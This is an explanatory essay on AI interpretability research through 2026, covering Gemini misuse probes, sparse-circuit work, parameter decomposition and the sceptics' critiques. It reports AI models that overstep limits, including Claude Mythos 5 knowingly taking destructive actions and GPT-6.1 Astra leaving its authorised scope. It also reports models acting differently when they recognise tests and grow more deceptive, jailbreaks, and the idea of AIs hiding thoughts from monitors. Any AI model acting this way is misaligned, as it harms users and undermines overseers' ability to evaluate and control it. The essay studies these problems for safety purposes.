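By April 2026, Anthropic was also routinely using activations to search transcripts from training. It built features for concepts such as deception and distress, selected transcripts in which they were exceptionally active, grouped these and had people read them. It did this for Claude Mythos Preview and again for Claude Opus 4.7. Suppressing Opus 4.7's recognition that it was being tested reportedly increased deceptive behaviour more than in any earlier model. Anthropic reportedly called the result moderately concerning and released the model. If so, a worrying finding from model internals changed how people should interpret the tests but did not stop the release.

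Other system cards from the year show that the original problem of evaluation awareness persisted. Anthropic lists it as a subject of the alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 recognized tests and reasoned about being graded at significant rates, sometimes without putting this into words.

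*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* is a critique of the alignment assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026). It argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises tests, and that monitors of its written reasoning miss whatever it doesn't write down. It also warns that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. The critique doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. But if it is right about the written reasoning, counts of how often a model mentions a test give only a minimum for how often it recognises one, and evidence from the model's internals matters more.

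Mythos 5 still sometimes recklessly takes destructive actions to achieve what a user wants, and Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that it is aware these actions are transgressive while it takes them. This finding has the most obvious consequences of those about Mythos 5. An investigator would want this sort of evidence about an agent's security flaw, though it doesn't show whether the model had any aim beyond finishing its task.

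Whether a model knows it is breaking a rule also matters for training. If a model deletes files because it doesn't know that it shouldn't, its developers can teach it the rule. If it already knows the rule, it probably needs training that gives the rule more weight relative to finishing the task. So far this finding counts as changing how people interpret other evidence, and it would count as changing training if Anthropic acted on it.

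### Probes that run in Gemini

Interpretability researchers have come closest to a clear success with safeguards. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers studied Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google has since deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini. Nanda and Shah are coauthors.

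A company can already detect such requests by having a second language model read each one. But if the second model is as capable as the first, the cost of serving users may double. A probe costs almost nothing to run, because Gemini computes the activations anyway. The dense probes that outperformed SAEs in March 2025 belong to the same family.

They have trouble with length. A simple linear probe scores each token and takes the average. Suppose 50 tokens about writing malware score 10 each, every other token scores −0.1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is

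(50 × 10 − 150 × 0.1) / 200 ≈ 2.4

and the probe raises the alarm. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, such as one containing a whole codebase, the same 50 tokens give an average of about −0.09 and the request gets through. (The scores are invented.)

One solution is to train on long prompts, but the team found that this made training more than ten times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues instead changed how the probe combines its scores. One of their designs uses the highest-scoring token, however long the prompt is:

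score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the output of a small neural network applied to token j's activations. Each vₕ is a learned direction used to detect something different, and the probe adds up the best match for each direction. The final design takes a weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and uses the highest average in the prompt, so a single odd token should have less influence.

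Cyberattacks are a hard subject for a monitor because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The researchers therefore penalised false alarms most heavily when they scored the classifiers. All of their test sets differed in kind from the data used to set the alarm threshold, and some contained types of prompt missing from training, including long attacks and known jailbreaks. The best probes made about as many weighted errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro when those models were asked to classify the same prompts, and fewer than the small Flash Lite. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

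Combining the two worked better still. The probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model, so the average cost of checking a request is

cost = cost of probe + (share passed on × cost of language model)

When the probe passed about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide. The combination still did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which by this formula means passing on about 2 per cent of prompts.

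The evidence for the Gemini probes meets most of the standard for changing a safeguard. The probes run in a real product, and the researchers compared them directly with the best alternative. Their advantage is mainly that they cost less, which can determine whether a company monitors everything or only a sample. The researchers didn't need to understand how Gemini represents a cyberattack, and they used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs automatically, to search for better designs. Whether such work should count as interpretability is a separate dispute.

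Kramár and colleagues say that their probing techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the monitor, and do not fully solve jailbreaks or attacks spread over several messages. The study covers what users type but not what the model writes. The tests also don't show how many real attacks the deployed probes stop, which would be the best measure of what they add.

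A monitor that detects users' malicious requests is easier to build than one that detects a model's own sabotage, because researchers can collect or write thousands of malicious requests. Google DeepMind would like to use probes as a first check for scheming and deception too, since they take little compute, but it has found conceptual problems with the straightforward ways of doing this.

### Reading what a model did in training

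Google DeepMind's researchers had language models read transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning and flag anything strange. This review turned up evaluation awareness and the line about fading trust in reality without using activations. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs, so almost any behaviour in the finished model that it rewarded should appear in some transcript, though behaviour the model learned at an earlier stage might not.

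The team presents the review mainly as a way to find unusual behaviour worth studying. The review is a reported finding on the scale. It could easily lead to a change in training, because a developer who knows which training tasks produce a bad habit can alter or remove them. The team would need to name such a change to show that the review had led to one.

Anthropic looks for similar things, but uses activations to choose the transcripts that people read. In principle this should catch cases where the internal state is suspicious but the text looks innocent. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison. A developer could run both methods on the same transcripts, have people check everything either one flagged, and count the real problems that only one method found. If searching by activations found few problems that a language model had missed, the rule of trying simple methods first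 would favour the language model.

### Evidence that affected release

In 2026, Anthropic raised its overall assessment of misalignment risk, citing its models' behaviour rather than a discovery about their internals. In July, its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) still described the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, as very low. By September, Anthropic had changed the assessment to "low". In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it attributes the greater uncertainty to recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, where its models had behaved harmfully in ways people could see without a probe.

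Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), published later that month, kept the same assessment. Its public announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), mainly cited the model's record score on the automated behavioural audit. It also said that Anthropic had added scenarios based on real incidents, and mentioned testing by outside evaluators. Anthropic's audits of the model's internals may have contributed to the decision to release it, but these summaries don't indicate that they were decisive.

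OpenAI that month shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a finding about behaviour, which an evaluator can test without access to activations by giving the model a task with limits and checking the log to see whether it went beyond them.

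It is unclear from the reported reason whether OpenAI also examined the model's internals. Doing so might have mattered less for the decision to wait than for what to do next, because it could help show whether the model had misunderstood its limits or knowingly exceeded them, as Mythos 5 apparently does. Interpretability would count as having changed the release only if OpenAI showed that it would have released the model on the behavioural results alone.

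This is hard to show for any company, because developers leave so much of the final decision to judgement. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a single model with two sets of safeguards, on 9 November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on their system card, Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was still low. But he called such assessments "a function of vibes", in which the company collects a lot of data and then decides how it feels about it. He wanted to know what result would have crossed the next threshold for biological risk.

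The same question applies to audits of a model's internals. Before testing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic could have announced that it would delay the release if suppressing the model's recognition of tests raised its rate of misbehaviour above Sonnet 4's 11 per cent. The actual result of 8 or 9 per cent would then have cleared the model for release under a rule that outsiders could check.

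## The case for keeping the ambitious goal

When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its recognition of tests, it could not tell from the model's behaviour whether it had also suppressed some of the model's ethics. Leo Gao of OpenAI sees problems of this kind as a reason to keep trying to understand networks fully. He makes the case in his December 2025 post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gives his personal view and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

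### Debuggers and lucky fixes

Gao compares behavioural experiments on a model to finding a bug by making a program print a few values as it runs, and an account of the model's mechanisms to a debugger. Each printout gives a little information, but together they can mislead. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the program directly, and she may find that several of her assumptions were false. An account of the model's mechanisms would help most with questions such as whether it is scheming, because a schemer and an honest model may behave identically. With a complete account of the computation, investigators could in principle tell from a single run whether an agent had written a security flaw carelessly or on purpose.

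Gao also expects AGI to be very different from today's models, so he wants knowledge that will outlast them. Developers who fix a model's behaviour without knowing why the fix works can't tell when it will fail, just like people who fix software by changing vaguely relevant settings until it works again. A fix they understand is more likely to keep working, and if it doesn't, they may at least see the failure coming. Gao writes that many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that the people using them are just hoping they last long enough.

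Gao's third argument answers a complaint from Nanda's team that it could not tell how much progress its SAE work was making. Gao agrees that a field needs good feedback but thinks ambitious interpretability already has it. Nobody can define full understanding exactly, but the same is true of AGI, and AI developers have still made rapid progress by raising scores. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest interpretability measures researchers can think of, so for now they use weaker measures and gradually tighten them. He admits that this creates bad incentives, because a paper that explains an old behaviour to a higher standard doesn't look like an advance, and he wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

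This answers only half of the complaint. Strict measures can show whether one explanation is better than another, but not how good an explanation has to be before a developer can rely on it.

### Putting the explanation in the network

One of Gao's measures tests whether people's descriptions of features are accurate. Researchers use the descriptions to predict the activations, replace the real values in the network with the predictions, and check whether the network still works. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*.

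Paulo and Belrose began by replacing the layer's neurons with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. It had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active at a time. A language model wrote a short description of each feature from texts that activated it. Another model was given the description and a new text, without the activations, and rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token. They rescaled these ratings to have the same spread as real activations, kept the highest 32 and ran the rest of the network on the result.

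The network predicted text about as badly as when they replaced the layer's output with zeros. On the scale of loss recovered, that is a score of roughly zero. Most of the trouble came from false alarms. If the rater correctly recognises a share *s* of the inactive features as inactive, the number it wrongly marks as active is about

32,768 × (1 − s)

At 99 per cent, there would be about 330 false alarms, ten times the number of features that should be active. The actual figure was around 80 per cent, which gives more than 6,500. Rescaling removed many of them but also some of the correct predictions.

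A description can therefore fit every text a researcher looks at and still be far too broad to run a network on. The rater in this experiment was a model with only 8 billion parameters, and a stronger rater given longer descriptions might do better.

### Causal scrubbing

Gao's other measure, for testing circuits, comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, which Redwood Research published in 2022, before turning to AI control. In this method, researchers take a hypothesis about how a network works, deduce which activations should be interchangeable if it is true, and swap them.

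Suppose a small network receives three numbers and has to determine whether at least one of the first two is above 3. A researcher thinks component A checks the first number, B checks the second and D combines the results. She thinks the third number and another component, C, don't matter.

A should compute the same result on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both, so she can replace A's activations on the first input with those from the second. She can replace D's with those from any input where the right answer is also yes, and C's with those from any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run. It works back from the output to the input, picking each permitted replacement at random. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well on average as before.

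If the researcher had claimed that B doesn't matter either, the test could give B its activations from (1, 2, 9). The network would then wrongly answer no to (0, 6, 7), where the second number is above 3 but the first isn't, and its average performance would fall.

Redwood uses activations from real inputs because zeros and averages can put a network in a state it never otherwise reaches. If a component always outputs 1 or −1, its average may be 0, which the later layers have never received. The later layers normally receive values like the one from another input, but that value carries no information about the current input.

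Redwood Research warns that the test won't eliminate every wrong hypothesis. Suppose A actually checks whether the first number is above 5, so the network gets (4, 0, 7) wrong and (8, 0, 7) right. The researcher's hypothesis treats 4 and 8 as equivalent, so the test swaps their activations. If the numbers are independent of one another, this moves the mistakes from some inputs to others without changing how many there are, so the wrong hypothesis passes.

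### Networks with most of their connections missing

Gao's main evidence of progress is a set of models trained to be easier to explain. In an ordinary (dense) network, a neuron can take input from nearly everything in the previous layer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the connection weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few inputs and outputs, so the network is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

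The researchers start with a dense network. After every training step, they keep the largest weights (the strengths of the connections) and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left. They trained all the models on Python code.

The researchers devised 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether quoted text in code should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while every other part of the network output only its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

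The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

A circuit that counts brackets provides a better test of understanding, because the researchers used it to predict a mistake. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another. The circuit estimates the depth by averaging a bracket signal over all the text so far:

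depth signal ≈ number of opening brackets / number of tokens

Two brackets in 10 tokens give a signal of 0.2, but two in 100 give only 0.02. The researchers predicted that a long enough list would push the signal below the threshold and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Google DeepMind's team accepts risky predictions of this kind as evidence of understanding.

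In his post, Gao compares these circuits with a well-known one that researchers found in GPT-2 Small in 2022, which completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit they described had more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the layers of neurons. The sparse models use half a dozen channels and neurons for tasks that Gao considers about as complex. His group's test was also somewhat stricter, because it replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text, not just over examples of the task.

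The comparison makes the progress look larger than it was, because the 2022 researchers explained an existing model, while Gao's group trained new ones to be explainable. Gao acknowledges the difference but guesses that his group's techniques can be extended to existing models. The 16-fold figure is fairer because it comes from applying the same search to both kinds of model. Gao's group also chose the three circuits it explained by hand partly because they looked simple, and each still took about a day. One of them, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set, was only partly clear.

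Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Widening the models while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made them more capable and more interpretable, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the leading ones.

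Gao and colleagues have two ideas for getting from small new models to large existing ones. One is to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that also appear in dense models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, perhaps only on a narrow subject such as deception, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early trial on a four-layer model, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second trial, on punctuation in code, worked less well. They also concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

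Gao wrote in December that connections picked at random from a sparse model were not nearly as interpretable as those in the selected circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) is more encouraging. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in models built to be sparse can be explained one at a time, which is not true of the dense models it used for comparison.

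### What full understanding would mean

One commenter asked Gao what ambitious interpretability is and what it would enable. The commenter argued that the goal is unattainable if it means a person could answer any question about an AI without handing the question to another system. The world is very detailed, the AI has absorbed much of that detail, and no one can hold it all in their head. Having plenty of time for each question wouldn't help enough, because to be certain of an answer, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it.

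Gao could aim only for answers much more robust than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this, but thought that self-repair and similar effects made even this hard in practice. The commenter also questioned calling this goal ambitious. They still liked most of the research Gao described and wanted it to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different AI systems, but they objected to justifying it by how good an impossible result would be.

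The first half of the dilemma seems right about individual people but too strict about explanations. No engineer knows every detail of an airliner, yet a company can check each part against its specification. A measure like causal scrubbing could automate some of the equivalent checking for a network. If researchers replaced everything an explanation left out and the network performed as before, they would have evidence that the omitted parts didn't matter, without having examined them all.

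But they would have that evidence only for the inputs they tested. Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether every region of possible inputs might have its own valid explanation while no single explanation covered them all. If so, even very good local explanations would not provide the guarantee Olah once hoped for.

The second half is harder to answer, because someone who gives up on completeness wants much the same thing as Nanda's team. The remaining difference is how they choose their work. A researcher in Gao's camp will spend a year making explanations more faithful even if no current task benefits, whereas Nanda's team wants to see a result on a task much sooner. The commenter wanted both kinds of work to continue, so the disagreement may be smaller than the two labels suggest.

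### When developers optimise against a signal

Another commenter defended ambitious work by pointing to a limitation of pragmatic methods. Many of these methods produce a signal, such as a probe's score for deception, which developers then try to improve, so Goodhart's law applies. If developers train the model to lower the score, the model may become more honest, or it may come to represent deception in a way the probe doesn't detect.

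Developers can slow an interpretability signal's loss of reliability by putting less pressure on it. Using the signal to compare several training methods puts less pressure on it than training directly against it, and choosing training data based on interpretability findings, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.5, puts even less. But one commenter expected every method of this kind to have a limit. Another added that in the worst case an AI could in effect encrypt its thoughts so that a monitor couldn't read them.

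Understanding a network might let developers get further, because if they know why a signal looks bad, they can correct the cause instead of optimizing the score. The commenter also thought that ambitious methods might be harder to fool under the same optimization pressure. That is a conjecture, since a network could presumably learn to mislead an elaborate method too. The argument also depends on ambitious interpretability working in time. The commenter thought it plausible that timelines are longer than a few years and that AI could do much of the research.

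### Whether the first dangerous systems will be familiar

Gao's claim that AGI will look very different from current models matters less if AGI comes soon. If it arrives within the few years that Google DeepMind's team is planning for, developers may still be using today's designs. The first dangerous systems would then probably resemble current models, so methods tested on current models would have a good chance of working on them.

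Recent experience is mixed on whether a method that works on one model will work on the next. Anthropic's steering experiment carried over from one Claude model to the next with new vectors. But reading the chain of thought became less reliable between two successive OpenAI models, so a method can evidently weaken even without a major change in model design.

But Gao's own evidence comes from small models trained on Python code, which probably differ more from today's leading models than today's models will from next year's. He replies that an interpretable version of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2, and so on. That is a reasonable way to do science, but it could take longer than a few years. His argument is stronger for the systems that come after the first dangerous ones, which nobody can experiment on yet.

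### Assistants that learn to explain

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 reply to Nanda and Gao, proposes a third approach. Its author thinks that pragmatic work pays too little attention to how networks build complex things out of simpler ones, and that ambitious work is very indirect and may be impossible. The approach is to train an AI assistant on a task it can do well only by learning about another model's internals, and to design the assistant so that people can access what it has learned.

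The author had just built such an assistant with colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes the assistant's two parts. An encoder reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and reduces each token's activations to 16 concepts from a set of 32,768. A decoder, an adapted copy of Llama, receives only those concepts and a question about the model, such as whether it is using a shortcut. Because the encoder never receives the question, its concepts have to be useful for many different questions.

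To train the system, the researchers cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. Llama reads the first 32, the encoder compresses Llama's activations on tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder predicts the last 16. This needs no labels, so the researchers can use as much text as they like. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its users.

In one test, researchers asked Llama for a very large prime number, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer as a "top-secret" hint. When they asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama usually answered that it had used clever mathematics. The decoder revealed the hint much more often than Llama did. In another test, a jailbreak that presented a dangerous request as part of a dream had succeeded against Llama. The decoder identified the harmful action half the time, compared with less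 than 30 per cent for every other method, including asking Llama itself.

These results are useful, but the short list of concepts often hurt the decoder's performance. The decoder was best at revealing the hint when the researchers removed the list and let it read the activations directly. On another jailbreak, removing the list more than tripled the decoder's success. The list lets people check the answers, but with some loss of accuracy. *Activation Oracles* (2025) takes a related approach, giving a language model activations directly, along with a question about them.

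The checking is also weaker than it first appears. When Llama refused 50 dangerous requests, it usually cited users' safety, but about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues regard this as independent support. But the same description also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept may have been active for other reasons. Measuring how often the concept is active on harmless requests would help show whether it is related to refusing.

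The approach is supposed to improve steadily with more data. The decoder kept improving, but the concepts barely became more readable after about 100 million tokens of training, and ordinary SAEs with 50 active features overtook them. Huang and colleagues suspect the training task may be too easy and suggest richer tasks.

According to the reply to Nanda and Gao, the assistant is ambitious because its training pushes it towards a complete understanding of the model, and pragmatic because people can test its answers. But the complete understanding would be in a second neural network, and people still wouldn't understand AI themselves. The commenter who posed the dilemma had specifically excluded handing questions to another system. As a source of answers that people can test, the assistant looks more like a pragmatic tool.

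### A challenge with 432 parameters

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, challenged proponents of ambitious interpretability to explain some very small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that do simple tasks. ARC's researchers thought they more or less fully understood one with 32 parameters, but they had failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

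The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and has to give the position of the second largest, which it does correctly 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC regards an explanation as a way to calculate that figure from the network's structure without running it on examples. The calculation has to compete with simply trying the network on random inputs. For a network with accuracy p, the typical error after N tries is

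√(p(1 − p) / N)

which is about 0.2 percentage points for 10,000 tries. ARC's challenge is to find a method that does at least as well with the same amount of computation.

For a network with 10 parameters, the researchers divided the possible inputs into a few regions, worked out what the network does in each, and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the real one. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of tries to match that estimate.

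ARC also has a stricter standard for full understanding, in which every surprising fact that an explanation relies on counts against it. A fact with one chance in 2ⁿ of being true adds n bits to the explanation's total. For the 10-parameter network, the total is about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly no more than training needed to select the network. Explaining a deeper network region by region would fail this standard, because the number of regions grows exponentially. The standard precisely defines one thing full understanding could mean, though it doesn't require that any person find the explanation enlightening. ARC calls its work ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not interpretability.

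In the larger network, the researchers found neurons that keep track of the largest number so far, or of the largest with one number left out. They used the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate. But they could account for only 5 of the trained network's 16 neurons and could not use what they knew to estimate its accuracy well.

ARC argues that language models can easily do this task, so anyone who wants to understand them fully should be able to explain this network first. The argument counts against the goal of complete understanding, but less against Gao's next steps, because his group trains sparse networks to avoid tangled ones like this, and the neurons ARC could explain were those with few connections.

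### Taking the weights apart

SAEs and transcoders describe a network's activations, but the parameters determine how it computes them. Researchers using parameter decomposition try to split the parameters into simple parts. In 2025 the method worked mainly on toy models, such as those in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025). A team led by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has since applied it to a small but complete language model with 67 million parameters.

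Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each matrix of weights W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction, v, in the incoming activations and writes to one direction, u, in the output. A second network learns to predict which parts the model needs for each token. Training then removes the other parts, wholly or partly, in many combinations, and penalises any change in the model's output.

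The combination of parts removed matters because their effects can cancel out. If one part adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so both would appear unnecessary in a simple test. Removing only one changes the score by 3. The researchers therefore also search for the most damaging combinations and train against them.

The result has about 10,000 parts in use, and the model needs an average of 205 of them for each token. Many respond to recognisable kinds of text, and some explain attention behaviour that is spread over several heads, which was hard to explain with earlier methods. The researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and they could predict the effect.

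By Gao's standards, the explanation is still loose. With only the parts that the method counts as needed, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. This compares well with the 10 per cent for the SAE on GPT-4, since that SAE replaced only one layer and this method replaced nearly the whole model, but the models are very different. The explanation also breaks under a long enough search for damaging combinations. After 20 steps the model's predictions had changed moderately, and after 160 they bore almost no relation to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not be desirable, though they agree that the method is not at all robust to the 160-step search.

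Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives reasons to expect faster progress. Researchers can measure everything in a network and repeat any experiment, which biologists can't do with a cell. The field is also small, with fewer than 150 people working on it full time in 2025, by Goodfire's guess. The company has a commercial interest in being optimistic, but it admits that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can ultimately be explained.

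Parameter decomposition has already reached larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) compares a new version with variants of the Goodfire method on three models. The largest, Qwen-3-8B, has more than 100 times as many parameters as Goodfire's model. The new version scored higher on all three, including on a measure of how well it localises what it finds. The comparison doesn't show how much of Qwen-3-8B either method explains. To find out, researchers would have to run the model on the needed parts alone, as Bushnaq and colleagues did with the small model, and report how much of its ability is left.

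## Whether the change concedes the sceptics' case

Parameter decomposition may yet bring the ambitious goal closer, but years before Google DeepMind's team changed course, several critics had argued that safety researchers should not wait for it. One was the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who deliberately left interpretability out of a 2021 survey of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. Commenting on Google DeepMind's December 2025 post, he thanked Nanda for writing it, since most people "pivot quietly", and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

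The team accepts some of the sceptics' claims and rejects others, so whether he was right depends on which claims one means.

### What the sceptics argued

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) wrote *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* in reply to Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer, and Nanda gave him feedback on it. Segerie had taught interpretability and steered students towards it, which he came to regret. He wrote that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". He wanted more people to work on governance, on explaining the risks to the public, and on keeping models reasoning in readable English.

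Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, criticised the field from inside in his "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence", a series of blog posts he discussed on the podcast AXRP (2023). He complained that researchers showed their best-looking examples, studied toy tasks and relied on experts to guess each mechanism by hand. Experts could do this, he argued, because the tasks were easy, whereas people use neural networks for tasks whose solutions they can't write down. He wanted researchers to compare interpretability with every other way of doing the same job, and to judge it by the same standard. Casper, Nanda and several Anthropic researchers co-wrote the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, so sceptics and proponents were never entirely separate groups.

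In their AI Frontiers essay of May 2025, Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called the returns on mechanistic interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and listed methods that had raised hopes and then disappointed. In one case, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in BERT, an early Google language model, but the pattern vanished when they used another dataset. In another, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that did one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also compared AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing every molecule. Similarly, Peter S. Park argues in *The limited upside of interpretability* that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do may be to run it in its environment, although coarse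 models of it might still be useful.

Their alternative was representation engineering, which Hendrycks had helped to develop. Researchers who use it look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. When the essay appeared, Google DeepMind's team had lowered the priority only of SAEs, as the website version correctly states. The AI Frontiers newsletter wrongly stated that the company had lowered the priority of mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

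Five claims recur in these writings, and the December post grants something on each of them:

| Sceptics' claim | What Google DeepMind's team grants | What it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Full reverse engineering will not work | Dictionary methods such as SAEs have made "limited progress towards reverse-engineering at best" | That it is useless or should stop |
| Safety does not need it | "near-complete reverse-engineering is not needed" | That researchers who work with internals have little to add |
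| Simpler methods usually do as well | The team was "pleasantly surprised by black-box methods' effectiveness" | That internals are never needed: it "can't think of an alternative method" likely to beat steering against recognition of tests |
| Interpretability has not changed a developer's decision | "If your thing is too complicated, no one will use it" | That nothing useful has come of it: there are "pragmatically useful applications to safety" |
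| The field took too much talent and money | SAEs did not seem useful enough to "justify the field's levels of investment" | That researchers should abandon reverse engineering, which is "one bet among several" |

Academic critics have also questioned whether the field's methods are sound. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists this criticism alongside those about tractability and the significance of results. The shift to pragmatic interpretability does little to answer it, because a researcher can be wrong about what a steering vector represents, just as with a circuit.

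### Agreement for different reasons

Google DeepMind's team gave up on full reverse engineering because the results were disappointing, so a better method could change the team's mind. Segerie's doubt was harder to resolve, because he couldn't see what the finished product would be. If researchers turned GPT-4 into readable code, he thought, people could use the code to build more powerful AI. If they explained the model in plain language, it was unclear whether the explanation should cover each token, sentence or paragraph. A map of the model's abilities might show that it can hack, but ordinary tests already show that. Pragmatic researchers mostly avoid this problem by starting with a particular question, which determines how much detail they need.

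Hendrycks and Hiscott relied more on size. A leading model fills terabytes, and they doubted that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is what a person can keep in mind. That would mean shrinking it by a factor of about a billion. A commenter on Segerie's post set a much looser standard, under which the explanation might be up to 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a trillion-parameter model, that would still be at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Olah had apparently expected an explanation as long as the Linux kernel, so the kilobyte argument rules out a kind of summary that he had not promised.

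Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about edge cases is better. A short explanation leaves out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and they think the risks often arise in those cases. The team similarly sees networks as having legible structure and a long tail of messy heuristics, but hopes to achieve a good deal with the structure alone. Neither side has measured how much of the danger is in the tail.

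The same commenter thought that mechanistic interpretability "probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful", and that it was very far from doing so. Anyone who accepts both statements should probably work on something else. The team agrees that success is far off but argues that partial understanding is useful. These positions don't flatly contradict each other, because the commenter was talking only about work that builds up from neurons and circuits. The commenter thought top-down methods could be useful without such success, and the team's best examples mostly involve steering vectors and probes, which are arguably top-down.

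The evidence on simpler methods also supports some sceptics more than others. When a linear probe beats an SAE, the simpler method still reads the model's activations. This supports Casper, who wanted fair comparisons, and Hendrycks, who wanted top-down methods, but not Segerie's advice to do without interpretability, unless probes don't count as interpretability. The shutdown study is better evidence for Segerie, since changing the prompt and reading Gemini's reasoning were enough. He also correctly suspected that Redwood had dropped interpretability because it had found easier ways to do the same things; Shlegeris and Greenblatt have since said much the same. Against the sceptics, the team cites one study in which SAEs seemed to make better classifiers for personal information, though they did worse on English-only data.

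Segerie's claim about practical use has held up less well. In 2023, drawing on Casper, he wrote that no interpretability technique was publicly known to be in production in a leading model such as ChatGPT. Probes now run in Gemini, and findings from Claude's internals contributed to a change in its training. But no developer has shown that such a finding changed its decision about whether to release a model, and neither the probes nor the change in training required reverse-engineering a circuit.

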